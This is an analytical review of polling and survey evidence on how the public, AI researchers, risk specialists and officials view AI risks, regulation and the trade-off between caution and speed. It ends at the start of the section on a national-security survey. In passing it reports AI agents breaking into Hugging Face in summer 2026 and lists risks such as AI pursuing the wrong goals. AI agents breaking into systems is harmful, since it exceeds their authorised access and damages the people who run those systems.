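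### Questions that impose a trade-off

Forced-choice questions prevent respondents from agreeing with everything. Gallup's question is one, and several other pollsters have also asked people to choose between caution and speed. In December 2025, Fox News offered registered voters a careful approach to managing AI's risks or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose the careful approach. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose between safe development and staying ahead, they split 73% to 23%. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred fast progress despite errors, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025).

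Between 73% and 80% of respondents chose caution in all four cases, even though the samples and the descriptions of what people would give up differed. Mentioning China did not noticeably reduce the majority, which is surprising given how often American politicians cite China as the reason not to slow down.

"Getting AI right" in the Axios Harris poll could mean avoiding an embarrassing chatbot, and Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep. Gallup's question also used the word "maintaining", which may have made the cautious option sound like leaving things as they are. The losses are vague too. Falling behind China is a real loss, but respondents don't know how far behind the US would fall or how that would affect their own lives. Slower development may not seem like a loss to the 65% of Americans who told YouGov (2026), in a poll that ended on June 1, that AI was advancing too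 quickly.

Many Americans want both caution on AI and American leadership in it. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% also wanted to keep the safety rules even if that slowed development, at least 59% must have held both views. In CBS's poll of 2,051 adults, conducted by YouGov from September 16 to 18, 2026, most respondents wanted AI development to slow down, and most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

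The United States can slow AI development and stay ahead of China if China slows down too, or if the American lead is large enough. Americans are not confident about that lead. In the Gallup survey, 22% thought their country was falling behind in AI and 12% thought it was moving ahead. If neither condition holds, the country has to choose between slowing down and staying ahead, and the Fox and Reuters/Ipsos results suggest that most people would choose to slow down. This conclusion is tentative because people who choose caution in a survey have not yet seen a Chinese company release a better model than any American one.

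How important people say the AI race is also depends on the wording. In AP-NORC's poll, fewer than half of adults said that competing with China was extremely or very important, while 79% in Gallup's poll said that a lead in AI was important. Gallup's figure probably includes people who think a lead is only somewhat important. Keeping an existing lead may also sound more attractive than "competing".

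### An experiment in seven countries

Conjoint experiments test priorities indirectly. Researchers show people complete proposals with randomly varied features and work out which features influenced their choices, rather than asking them directly whether they prefer safety or innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report one such experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They ran it in December 2025 with 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

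Respondents first read a short, balanced introduction to AI in one of three areas: the workplace, policing or warfare. They then saw two hypothetical proposals for regulating it, side by side. Each proposal had three features with two possible values:

- its purpose, which was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI;
- who would develop the rules, either government authorities or technology firms;
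- where the rules would apply, either nationally or internationally.

Respondents chose the proposal they preferred from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. They compared three pairs in each area, nine in total. A computer assigned the features at random, so safety-first proposals were as likely as innovation-first ones to involve governments or international rules. If people chose the safety-first proposals more often, the stated purpose must have been the reason.

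Respondents across the seven countries chose safety-first proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. Because they picked one proposal from every pair, the average proposal won 50% of the time, so this gap means safety-first proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation-first proposals about 44%. The other features mattered much less. Government authority and international rules each added about 3 points.

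Taken at face value, 56% looks far weaker than the 80% in Gallup's poll, but part of the difference is arithmetic. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose. If both were safety-first, one of them had to win and the other had to lose, so safety-first proposals won exactly half the time in those pairs whatever the respondent thought. Only the other 57% of pairs tested the preference. If *p* is the share who chose safety in those pairs, then

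0.43 × 0.50 + 0.57 × *p* ≈ 0.56,

which gives a *p* of about 0.61. When the two purposes competed directly, safety won by roughly 61% to 39%, and among Americans by about 65% to 35%.

That is still below 80%. Inattention explains only a little of the difference. Nearly four in ten respondents failed a demanding attention check, but Lundgren and Tallberg found only slightly stronger preferences among those who passed. A better explanation is that an innovation-first proposal was still a proposal to regulate AI, so respondents who wanted rules could choose it and still get them. The ratings support this, since innovation-first proposals scored above the midpoint of the scale on average, and a safety purpose raised a proposal's rating by only 0.2 points out of 7.

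Respondents chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, which gives a sense of how firm their preferences were. Random assignment prevents this from biasing the other results, but position alone moved choices about half as much as a direct contest between safety and innovation did.

The size of the preference varied a great deal between countries. The last column below applies the calculation above to each of them.

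| Country | Agreement that AI needs regulation (1–7) | Advantage of safety-first proposals (points) | Approximate share choosing safety in a direct contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.5 | 22 | 69% |
| Germany | 5.3 | 21 | 68% |
| United States | 5.4 | 17 | 65% |
| South Africa | 5.1 | 14 | 62% |
| Brazil | 5.3 | 9 | 58% |
| India | 4.8 | 3 | 53% |
| China | 5.6 | 1 | 51% |

China has the highest agreement that AI needs regulation but the weakest preference for safety as the purpose of that regulation, so support for regulation evidently doesn't imply support for putting safety first, at least there.

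The Chinese result is not statistically significant, so chance alone could have produced it. Still, the study was large enough to rule out a preference anywhere near the American or British one, since the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 3 points. Chinese respondents were not choosing carelessly either, because they preferred government authorities to technology firms by 10 points, the largest such difference in any of the seven countries. India's result also just misses significance when the sample is weighted, but it is less certain because some Indian respondents from underrepresented groups count for as much as 17 people each. Without weights, both results become significant but remain small.

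Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about growth driven by technology. They also found that people who considered AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them badly had a stronger preference for safety. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI, so optimism could explain much of the gap between countries. Left–right ideology made little difference.

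They also compared people of high and low social status. The 1,632 people in the high-status group had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, while the 6,446 in the other group had none of these. In the high-status group, the advantage of safety-first proposals was 8.5 points smaller, and the advantage of government over company rules was 8.6 points larger. High-status people were less willing to let technology firms write the rules, so their weaker preference for safety-first proposals does not mean they were simply more friendly to the industry.

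The researchers did not plan this comparison and describe it as exploratory. It also combines all seven countries. About 48% of Indian respondents and 35% of Chinese had high incomes by their country's standards, compared with 13% of Americans, so the high-status group probably contains many people from the two countries where the preference for safety was weakest. Some of the 8.5-point gap may therefore reflect differences between countries rather than classes. The group also includes few officials or AI researchers, so the comparison provides little evidence of what they think.

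The experiment's proposals were also hypothetical and stated only a purpose, without saying what a safety-first law would forbid or how much innovation it would prevent. "People's safety against AI harms" could mean protection from biased policing or from an autonomous missile, and the workplace introduction was about lost jobs. The 12 points therefore measure a preference for safety in the broad sense that surveys usually give it, rather than support for preventing loss of control. The survey took place several months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and preferences that depend on perceived risk may have changed since.

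### How AI ranks among other issues

Even a strong preference for safe AI may not matter much to someone who rarely thinks about AI. In early October 2026, Navigator asked Americans to pick the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. Twenty-one percent chose AI, about the same share as chose crime or taxes, while 61% chose inflation and the cost of living, 44% chose jobs and the economy, and 41% chose health care.

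Even when they could choose five issues, 79% of people left AI out. But the share who chose it rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the fastest growth of any issue Navigator tested this year. Even if each poll had covered only 500 people, the 10-point rise since August would be more than twice the margin of error for the difference.

The summer's break-ins did not noticeably change how many people were worried about AI, but the issue became more urgent to the public in the same months. The break-ins may have led people who had been uneasy about AI for years to think that politicians should do something. The midterm campaign over data centers could equally explain the change, since Navigator's category was AI in general and someone who picked it may have been thinking of their electricity bill.

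Open-ended questions are a stricter test of priority. A pollster asks for the most important problem facing the country without offering a list, so people mention AI only if it is already on their minds. The closest evidence comes from a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland, reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). People who had received no prompting ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among other problems. The survey took place more than a year before Navigator's latest poll, so AI would probably rank higher now in the United States.

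Internet searches also indicate what people think about when no pollster is asking. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news spread about teenagers who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots.

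A survey on October 20 and 21, 2025, tested which AI harms might persuade people to act. The 1,063 American respondents compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, they saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling, so they could not rate every message highly. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality, mental health and extinction did worse, with extinction last overall. Extinction was last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

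Warnings about extinction might still persuade many people even though they were the weakest of the six themes, because the method only ranks messages against one another. Nobody in the experiment signed a petition or contacted a politician. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single one could shift the average. An unusual message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and a different set of extinction messages might have done better. The jobs theme did well but may not lead to much political action, because participants in focus groups tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and seldom connected their job worries to politics.

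The researchers also have a stake in the question, since several of them work on campaigns about AI risk and they argue in their paper for talking about everyday harms. But they write as people who take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about extinction to fail. Their result also agrees with polls in which respondents had to say which risks are likely. Navigator's 2026 results don't clearly show that priorities have changed. A category that included threats to humanity beat the economy by 44% to 35%, but it also included scams and cyberattacks, so we can't tell how many people chose it because of extinction.

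The preference for caution over speed holds up best across all these tests. A clear majority of Americans choose caution in every forced-choice question, regardless of who funded the poll, and a smaller majority do in the conjoint experiment. Republicans share this preference in the polls that report results by party. It also appears in Germany and the United Kingdom, but hardly in China. Support for stopping development altogether falls to between a fifth and a third when respondents can choose regulation or a slowdown instead. Nobody has shown that most people would still prefer caution if it required a concrete personal sacrifice, or that their preference is mainly about losing control of AI.

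Most people who want more regulation of AI do not treat it as urgent. In Navigator's October survey, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation, and 21% put AI among the top five issues they want Washington to deal with. Even if all of that 21% wanted more regulation, more than two-thirds of the people who want it would have left AI out of their top five.

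## What AI researchers and risk specialists think

AI researchers are more hopeful about AI than the public, but many of them also think it could go disastrously wrong. In one recent survey, about half of respondents put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more. In another, only 3% named extinction as their greatest worry. These results are compatible because a researcher can think extinction is a real possibility and still worry more about something else.

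Both surveys covered AI researchers, meaning people who publish work on AI. A third study covered risk specialists, who examine the harms AI might do and how to prevent them. Some people belong to both groups, but many risk specialists work on policy or law and have never built a model.

### The chance of a very bad outcome

AI Impacts, a research organisation that focuses on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, the organisers invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading conferences or in one journal. About 10% responded. The organisers removed those they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 people in the analysis.

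The best-known question asks how likely it is that further progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 18.3%. When the organisers pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania points out that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He thinks these answers show a field that can't agree on anything. The disagreement is large, but about three-quarters gave at least 1%, so most of them agree that the risk is not negligible.

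News reports often shorten the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts how headlines after the previous round said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But that figure also covers outcomes in which people survive with no power over their future.

The median answer doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose much less from the 16.2% that Kestin and Soares give for 2023. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest change in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

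Researchers who see a serious risk do not necessarily want to slow down. Asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of the survey's respondents chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one, and 29% the current one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9%. By contrast, 63% of American adults in Pew's February 2026 survey said AI was advancing too quickly, though the two surveys were more than a year apart.

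Researchers agreed more about safety research, with 72% wanting more of it. As in many polls of the public, though, they weren't told what they would have to give up for it.

### Why so few name extinction as their main worry

A team at University College London surveyed AI researchers between June 20 and July 22, 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey as probably the largest of its kind. The team asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", then read 3,718 answers and sorted them into categories.

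No single worry dominated, with malicious use the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%. The team concludes that most researchers see AI as a "normal technology", whose dangers come mainly from how people use it, and that speculative threats get too much attention in public debate.

This is compatible with a median of 10% in the AI Impacts survey. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will permanently disempower humanity and a 90% chance that it will flood elections with convincing fake videos. She would answer 10% if asked for the probability of disempowerment, but she may well name fake videos if asked for her greatest worry. If every researcher answered this way, the median would be 10% and nobody would name existential risk. Conversely, a person who puts extinction at 2% might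 name it first because it would be so much worse than anything else.

It is reasonable to question how firmly researchers hold an estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe when they worry more about fake videos. But people often worry more about familiar problems than about larger, more remote ones, and the London team asked about worry, not about which harm would be greatest in expectation.

The AI Impacts survey provides the best evidence that the two results are compatible, because both appeared in the same sample. Respondents' median estimate of the chance of disaster was 10%, but more of them were concerned about misinformation than about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. According to Portfolio, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread over the next 30 years deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion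 and 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

The 3% also depends on how the London team defined its categories. It counted existential risk separately from "alignment and control" (4.0%), which covers worries about keeping AI in line with human values, and from "advanced AI", "disempowerment" and unspecified fears about safety. These five categories add up to 12%, and the true share is at most that, because one answer could fall into as many as three categories. Malicious use is also part of AI safety, even in the narrow sense. The survey is good evidence that few researchers put extinction first, but it doesn't show that few of them care most about safety.

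### The dispute over asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the design of the AI Impacts survey undermines its findings. They say that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. It also, they say, hides how uncertain and divided researchers are, and leaves no room for people who would describe the risks in other terms. They add that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the survey.

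Grace (2025), who has led all four rounds, defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She writes that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey is, and accepts that her brief account of the 2022 round may have partly caused them. The London team refers its readers to her response.

Another part of the survey provides the strongest evidence for the critics. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance that it would be possible to automate every occupation by 2098. The two events sound nearly the same, and the organisers can't fully explain the 56-year difference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports an even larger difference, of more than 69 years, in the 2023 round. Researchers whose forecasts depend this much on wording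 can't have a very precise idea of the future.

The question about extinction and disempowerment held up better. The average across its three versions was 18.2%, almost the same as for the general version alone. The complaint about hidden disagreement is only partly fair, since anyone who looks beyond the median can see how widely the answers vary. The organisers themselves warn that expert estimates of an unprecedented risk may be inaccurate. The probabilities are poor forecasts, but unlike answers to a question about a single greatest worry, they show how many researchers are unwilling to dismiss the risk.

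### What risk specialists expect by 2030

Researchers at the University of Queensland and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 272 specialists in 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI, ranging from discrimination and fraud to AI that pursues the wrong goals. Their study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. This is meant to remove disagreements that come from misunderstanding a question and to stop famous or forceful people from swaying the group. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

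For each risk they knew about, the specialists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone who put 20 points on "catastrophic" was giving it a 20% chance. The specialists did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would add no new protections against AI risks ("business as usual"), then assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

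Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table gives the averages for five of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 22% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
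| AI pursuing the wrong goals | 17% | 9% |

The threshold for "catastrophic" is much lower here than in the AI Impacts question. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would more than $100 billion in financial losses or the collapse of democracy across the world. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial run because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. A specialist could therefore expect a catastrophe by 2030 without expecting many deaths. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same period.

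It is tempting to add the 18 figures together, but 18 risks at 10% each would make 180%, which can't be a probability. The sum would be the expected number of risks that turn catastrophic, not the chance that at least one does. That chance depends on how far the risks overlap. Take the first two rows of the table. If weapons and cyberattacks caused a catastrophe only in cases where dangerous capabilities did too, the chance of at least one would be just 22%. If the two were independent, it would be

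1 − (0.78 × 0.79) ≈ 0.38,

or 38%, and if they could never happen together it would be 43%. With 18 risks the range is far wider. Eighteen independent risks of exactly 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, while 18 that always occurred together would give 10%.

The risks overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would count under both of the first two rows, and a race between developers would make several other risks worse. The specialists did not estimate the combined chance. Each specialist also rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and a combined figure would mix the beliefs of different groups.

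The specialists expected pragmatic efforts to reduce the harm from every risk, but they still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five of them, including unemployment and inequality, and environmental damage. The size of the reduction is hard to interpret because the study didn't specify what the efforts would consist of. One specialist may have imagined a few voluntary tests and another a system of licences.

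When all the specialists picked the three risks that concerned them most, only 27% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks. Like AI researchers, people who work on AI risk disagree about which risk matters most. They agreed more about who should act. For nearly every risk, they assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged AI users and the wider public to be the most exposed to harm but much less responsible for preventing it. Two-thirds of the researchers in the London survey likewise said that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects on the world.

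### How experts differ from the public

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI's benefits than the public is. The Pew Research Center questioned 1,013 experts for a 2025 survey. Portfolio reports that 56% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. But both groups in the survey wanted more regulation, according to O’Donovan and colleagues.

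The London survey shows the same pattern, using British polls from 2023 for comparison. Among the researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Among the British public the figures were 57% and 28%. More than a third of the public could see no way in which AI might improve people's lives, but fewer than 1% of the researchers said so. (The researchers came from 92 countries, although those working in Britain did not differ much from the rest.)

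The public and the researchers agreed much more about harms. From a list of possible negative effects, both chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime as their top three. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact.

Many experts see both large benefits and large risks in AI, which makes their optimism easier to reconcile with their support for rules. In another survey that the London team describes, Luye Bao and colleagues found that 41% of 2,352 AI scientists rated both as high, compared with 21% of the public. A person with that view has good reason to want AI developed and to want someone to check it, so an expert's high estimate of the benefits is poor evidence that they oppose regulation.

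The public's gloomier outlook doesn't seem to come from expecting AI to advance faster. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, runs a panel of experts and compares their forecasts with the public's. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median answer was 10%. Most of the panel's forecasts, in turn, fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

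### Who answers and who is missing

The large researcher surveys have small margins of error, but these are misleading because most of the people invited never replied. For the finding that 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of disaster, chance alone accounts for about 2.5 points either way. Non-response could matter far more. If only 30% of the people who ignored the invitation would have given such an answer, the figure for everyone invited would be

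0.10 × 51% + 0.90 × 30% ≈ 32%.

Nobody knows what the others would have said, so the true figure could also be higher than 51%.

The London survey has the same problem. Its 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The analysis uses 4,260 responses, from about 4% of the 99,516 people invited. The questionnaire was available only in English.

Selection bias could skew expert surveys in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Saeri and colleagues suspect that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are more worried than other experts. Both can be right, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful has reason to be both more hopeful and more worried.

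The Delphi study is the most exposed to the second kind of bias. Its organisers invited some participants by name, while others volunteered through a public form. All needed experience or publications related to AI risk. Each rated the risks they specialised in, which are probably the ones they take most seriously. The study is a reasonable guide to what concerned specialists think, but not to opinion across the field.

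Self-selection can greatly change the answers. Before the Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their average estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average in 2023. Small changes to the question and the passage of time probably explain only part of the difference.

The surveys would have missed many of the people who build the most capable models even if everyone invited had responded. AI Impacts found its respondents through published papers, and frontier developers have published less and less in the venues it used. Its organisers think the survey underrepresents these companies' researchers as a result. In the London survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The rest came from government and all kinds of companies, so their answers can't represent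 those of people at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Limited evidence suggests that researchers inside AI companies see AI differently from those at universities. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier developers and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The university researchers were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. Interviews with 25 people can reveal such a difference, but the sample is too small to measure its size.

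Public statements by insiders are harder to generalise from. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he claimed that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. No representative survey of AI companies' staff supports this claim. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist who agreed with him, works on keeping AI in line with human values, a job that probably attracts people who already think the danger is serious.

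More than 1,250 people have signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. ACS's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*, a news article from an Australian computing society, presents the letter as a plea to slow AI down. The passage it quotes is more cautious and says that the world "may need the option to buy time" and lacks the means to do so. A researcher could sign that without wanting a slowdown today. The signatures also aren't a measure of what share of these companies' researchers agree, because there is no count of those who saw the letter and decided not to sign.

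The large surveys also predate the break-ins of summer 2026, so researchers may have become more worried since. The one later poll, by the news site Cybernews, is too small to show whether they have. It questioned 103 researchers between October 1 and 9, 2026, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Almost 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems slowed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. Sandle (2026), apparently describing the same poll in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, says that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. Of the researchers polled, 48.5% still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29% expected it to be bad.

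## What officials and national-security professionals think

There is much less evidence about officials' views on AI than about the public's. The available surveys suggest that officials also worry about AI, but that those who work on national security are less willing than the public to put safety ahead of speed. Many officials also feel they don't know enough about AI to make decisions on it.

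Officials are few and busy, and some can't discuss their work. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute says her organisation found people in national security "very difficult to reach in the past" (quoted in Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

When researchers do reach officials, they often ask about something other than worry about AI. Polling of the public offers a contrast. In a spring 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 54% of American adults described themselves as cautious about advances in AI and 47% as concerned. The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, but the results in Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) are about how they use AI. For example, 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. The Institute for Family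 Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of congressional staff wanted a combination of federal and state rules for AI, but an aide could give that answer whether or not AI worried them.

The most useful recent source is the survey by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) in *AI and the Future of National Security*, which included questions about catastrophe. But it had only 111 respondents, and most of the larger studies of officials are several years old.

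### Local and state officials, 2021 to 2023

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships. The first had 524 respondents in spring 2022, and the second had 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

Most of these officials expected AI to cause social and political harm between 2025 and 2050. Across the two waves, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation, 64% weaker data security, 59% more political polarisation and 53% threats to American democracy. They were less sure about the economy, with 48% expecting AI to reduce jobs in their community, 17% expecting it to add them, and 62% expecting it to help innovation. About a quarter had no opinion on whether AI would affect international conflict.

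Their views became much more negative between the waves, as the table shows in percentages.

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56 | 74 |
| Government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75 | 84 |
| Government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43 | 68 |
| Overall effect of AI up to 2100 will be negative | 35 | 55 |
| Overall effect of AI up to 2100 will be positive | 37 | 22 |

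Overall support for regulation changed by 18 points between the two waves. If both were simple random samples, chance could explain a change of about 6 points. Republican support rose by 25 points, which halved the gap between the parties. Democrats and Republicans had mostly similar expectations of harm, so their remaining disagreement was more about what the government should do than about how dangerous AI is.

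Local officials became more worried about AI at about the same time as the public. Pew's measure of American concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, and the share of local officials with a negative long-term view rose by 20 points over roughly the same period. The surveys asked different questions, so the larger rise doesn't prove that officials' views changed more. Hatz and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT drove the rise in support for regulation, though they can't rule out other influences.

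Most officials supported stricter data-privacy rules (80%) and regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair (72%). But 58% rejected a universal basic income as a response to AI.

Only 30% of local officials said they would feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI in their position, while 52% said they would not. Most (57%) also thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, which gave them little reason to learn more.

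The evidence on state legislators is even older and much thinner. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff describe a survey for which they emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Only 129 legislative offices, about 2%, took part. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of almost 9 points, and people who answer an email about AI policy are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. With a higher response rate, the results could have been compared directly with those of an earlier survey of the public and experts, which had many of the same questions.

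They found early support for AI regulation in both parties, which they attribute partly to the lack of an established party line. They argue that cooperation later became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones. This is compatible with the narrowing gap among local officials, because Republicans and Democrats can increasingly agree that the government should regulate AI and still disagree about particular laws.

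Schiff and Schiff also ran an experiment in late 2021, emailing each of about 7,300 state legislators a randomly chosen message about AI and recording who clicked on its links or signed up for a webinar. Legislators who received a story, such as one about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, engaged 30% more than those who received only basic information about the organisation behind the email. Messages about social and ethical effects drew as much engagement as messages about the economy and competition between countries. Legislators were therefore willing to read about AI's harms, but they may have clicked out of curiosity rather than worry.

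### Members of Parliament and Congress

In May 2023, YouGov surveyed 108 British MPs for Appraise, a network for people who work on AI policy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt that they understood its implications for citizens and society. Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI* adds that 45% thought AI was developing too quickly, 22% disagreed, and 69% had no confidence that existing regulators could govern it. The margin of error is about 9 points, so the survey shows that more MPs agreed than disagreed that AI was developing too quickly, but not whether a majority agreed.

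MPs also worried about misleading content. In a YouGov survey for Appraise, 67% of MPs were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content (Carter, *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do*).

Public statements can partly fill the gap for the US Congress. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a forum post from January 2026, describes an attempt to collect every member's statements with one AI model and score them with another. Its author acknowledges that the results are noisy. Roughly 20 members had publicly taken seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. The search found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress.

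Taking AGI seriously did not always mean worrying about safety. Of the 21 members whom the post lists by name, seven talked mainly about losing a race with China. But one of the seven, Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin, introduced a bill in March 2026 to restrict the military's use of AI in lethal force, domestic spying and nuclear weapons. Either her priorities changed within two months or her earlier statements did not reflect them well. One of the post's readers pointed out that a politician can also express worry in public and then vote against every bill on the subject.

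Some members of Congress from both parties express severe fears about AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news article republished by the office of Rep. Dave Min, a California Democrat, describes a House subcommittee's discussion with AI executives and academics in April 2026. Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Democrat from Florida, said he had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible guardrails. Others were more concerned about fake pornography, the handling of government data and AI's energy use. The members at a meeting about AI are not a random sample of Congress, so the article shows that such fears exist in both parties but not how common they are.

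### A campaign group's account from Westminster

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes how British politicians reacted when García Martínez explained AI risk to them in person. She works for ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter regulation. Between late 2024 and May 2025 she briefed more than 70 members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords, and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Her account is personal testimony, written mainly as advice to other advocates, and not a survey.

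She estimates that 80–85% of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI and had mostly used chatbots for simple tasks. Their staff knew slightly more, but an MP usually has only three to five staff members, many of whom mainly deal with constituents' problems. One staff member said that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. One parliamentarian assumed that an AI company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous.

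One in three of the politicians then publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, which acknowledges a risk of human extinction from AI and calls for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. García Martínez puts more weight on this than on their compliments, because parliamentarians are usually too polite to say a meeting was a waste of time. She is right that public support is a stronger signal, but it doesn't show how many British politicians were worried beforehand. These politicians had all agreed to a meeting and had just heard one side of the argument, and ControlAI had sought out some of them for their interest in AI.

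Her account is more convincing on how little they knew. An advocate has an incentive to exaggerate support for her campaign, but less reason to invent the confusion she met. This part of her account also matches the 2023 poll, in which few MPs said they understood what AI would mean for society.

### The 2026 survey of national-security professionals

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues and published it on September 2, 2026. Of the 111 respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, typically for about ten years. They included retired generals, former under secretaries and former National Security Council staff. The Defense and State Departments were the most common workplaces.

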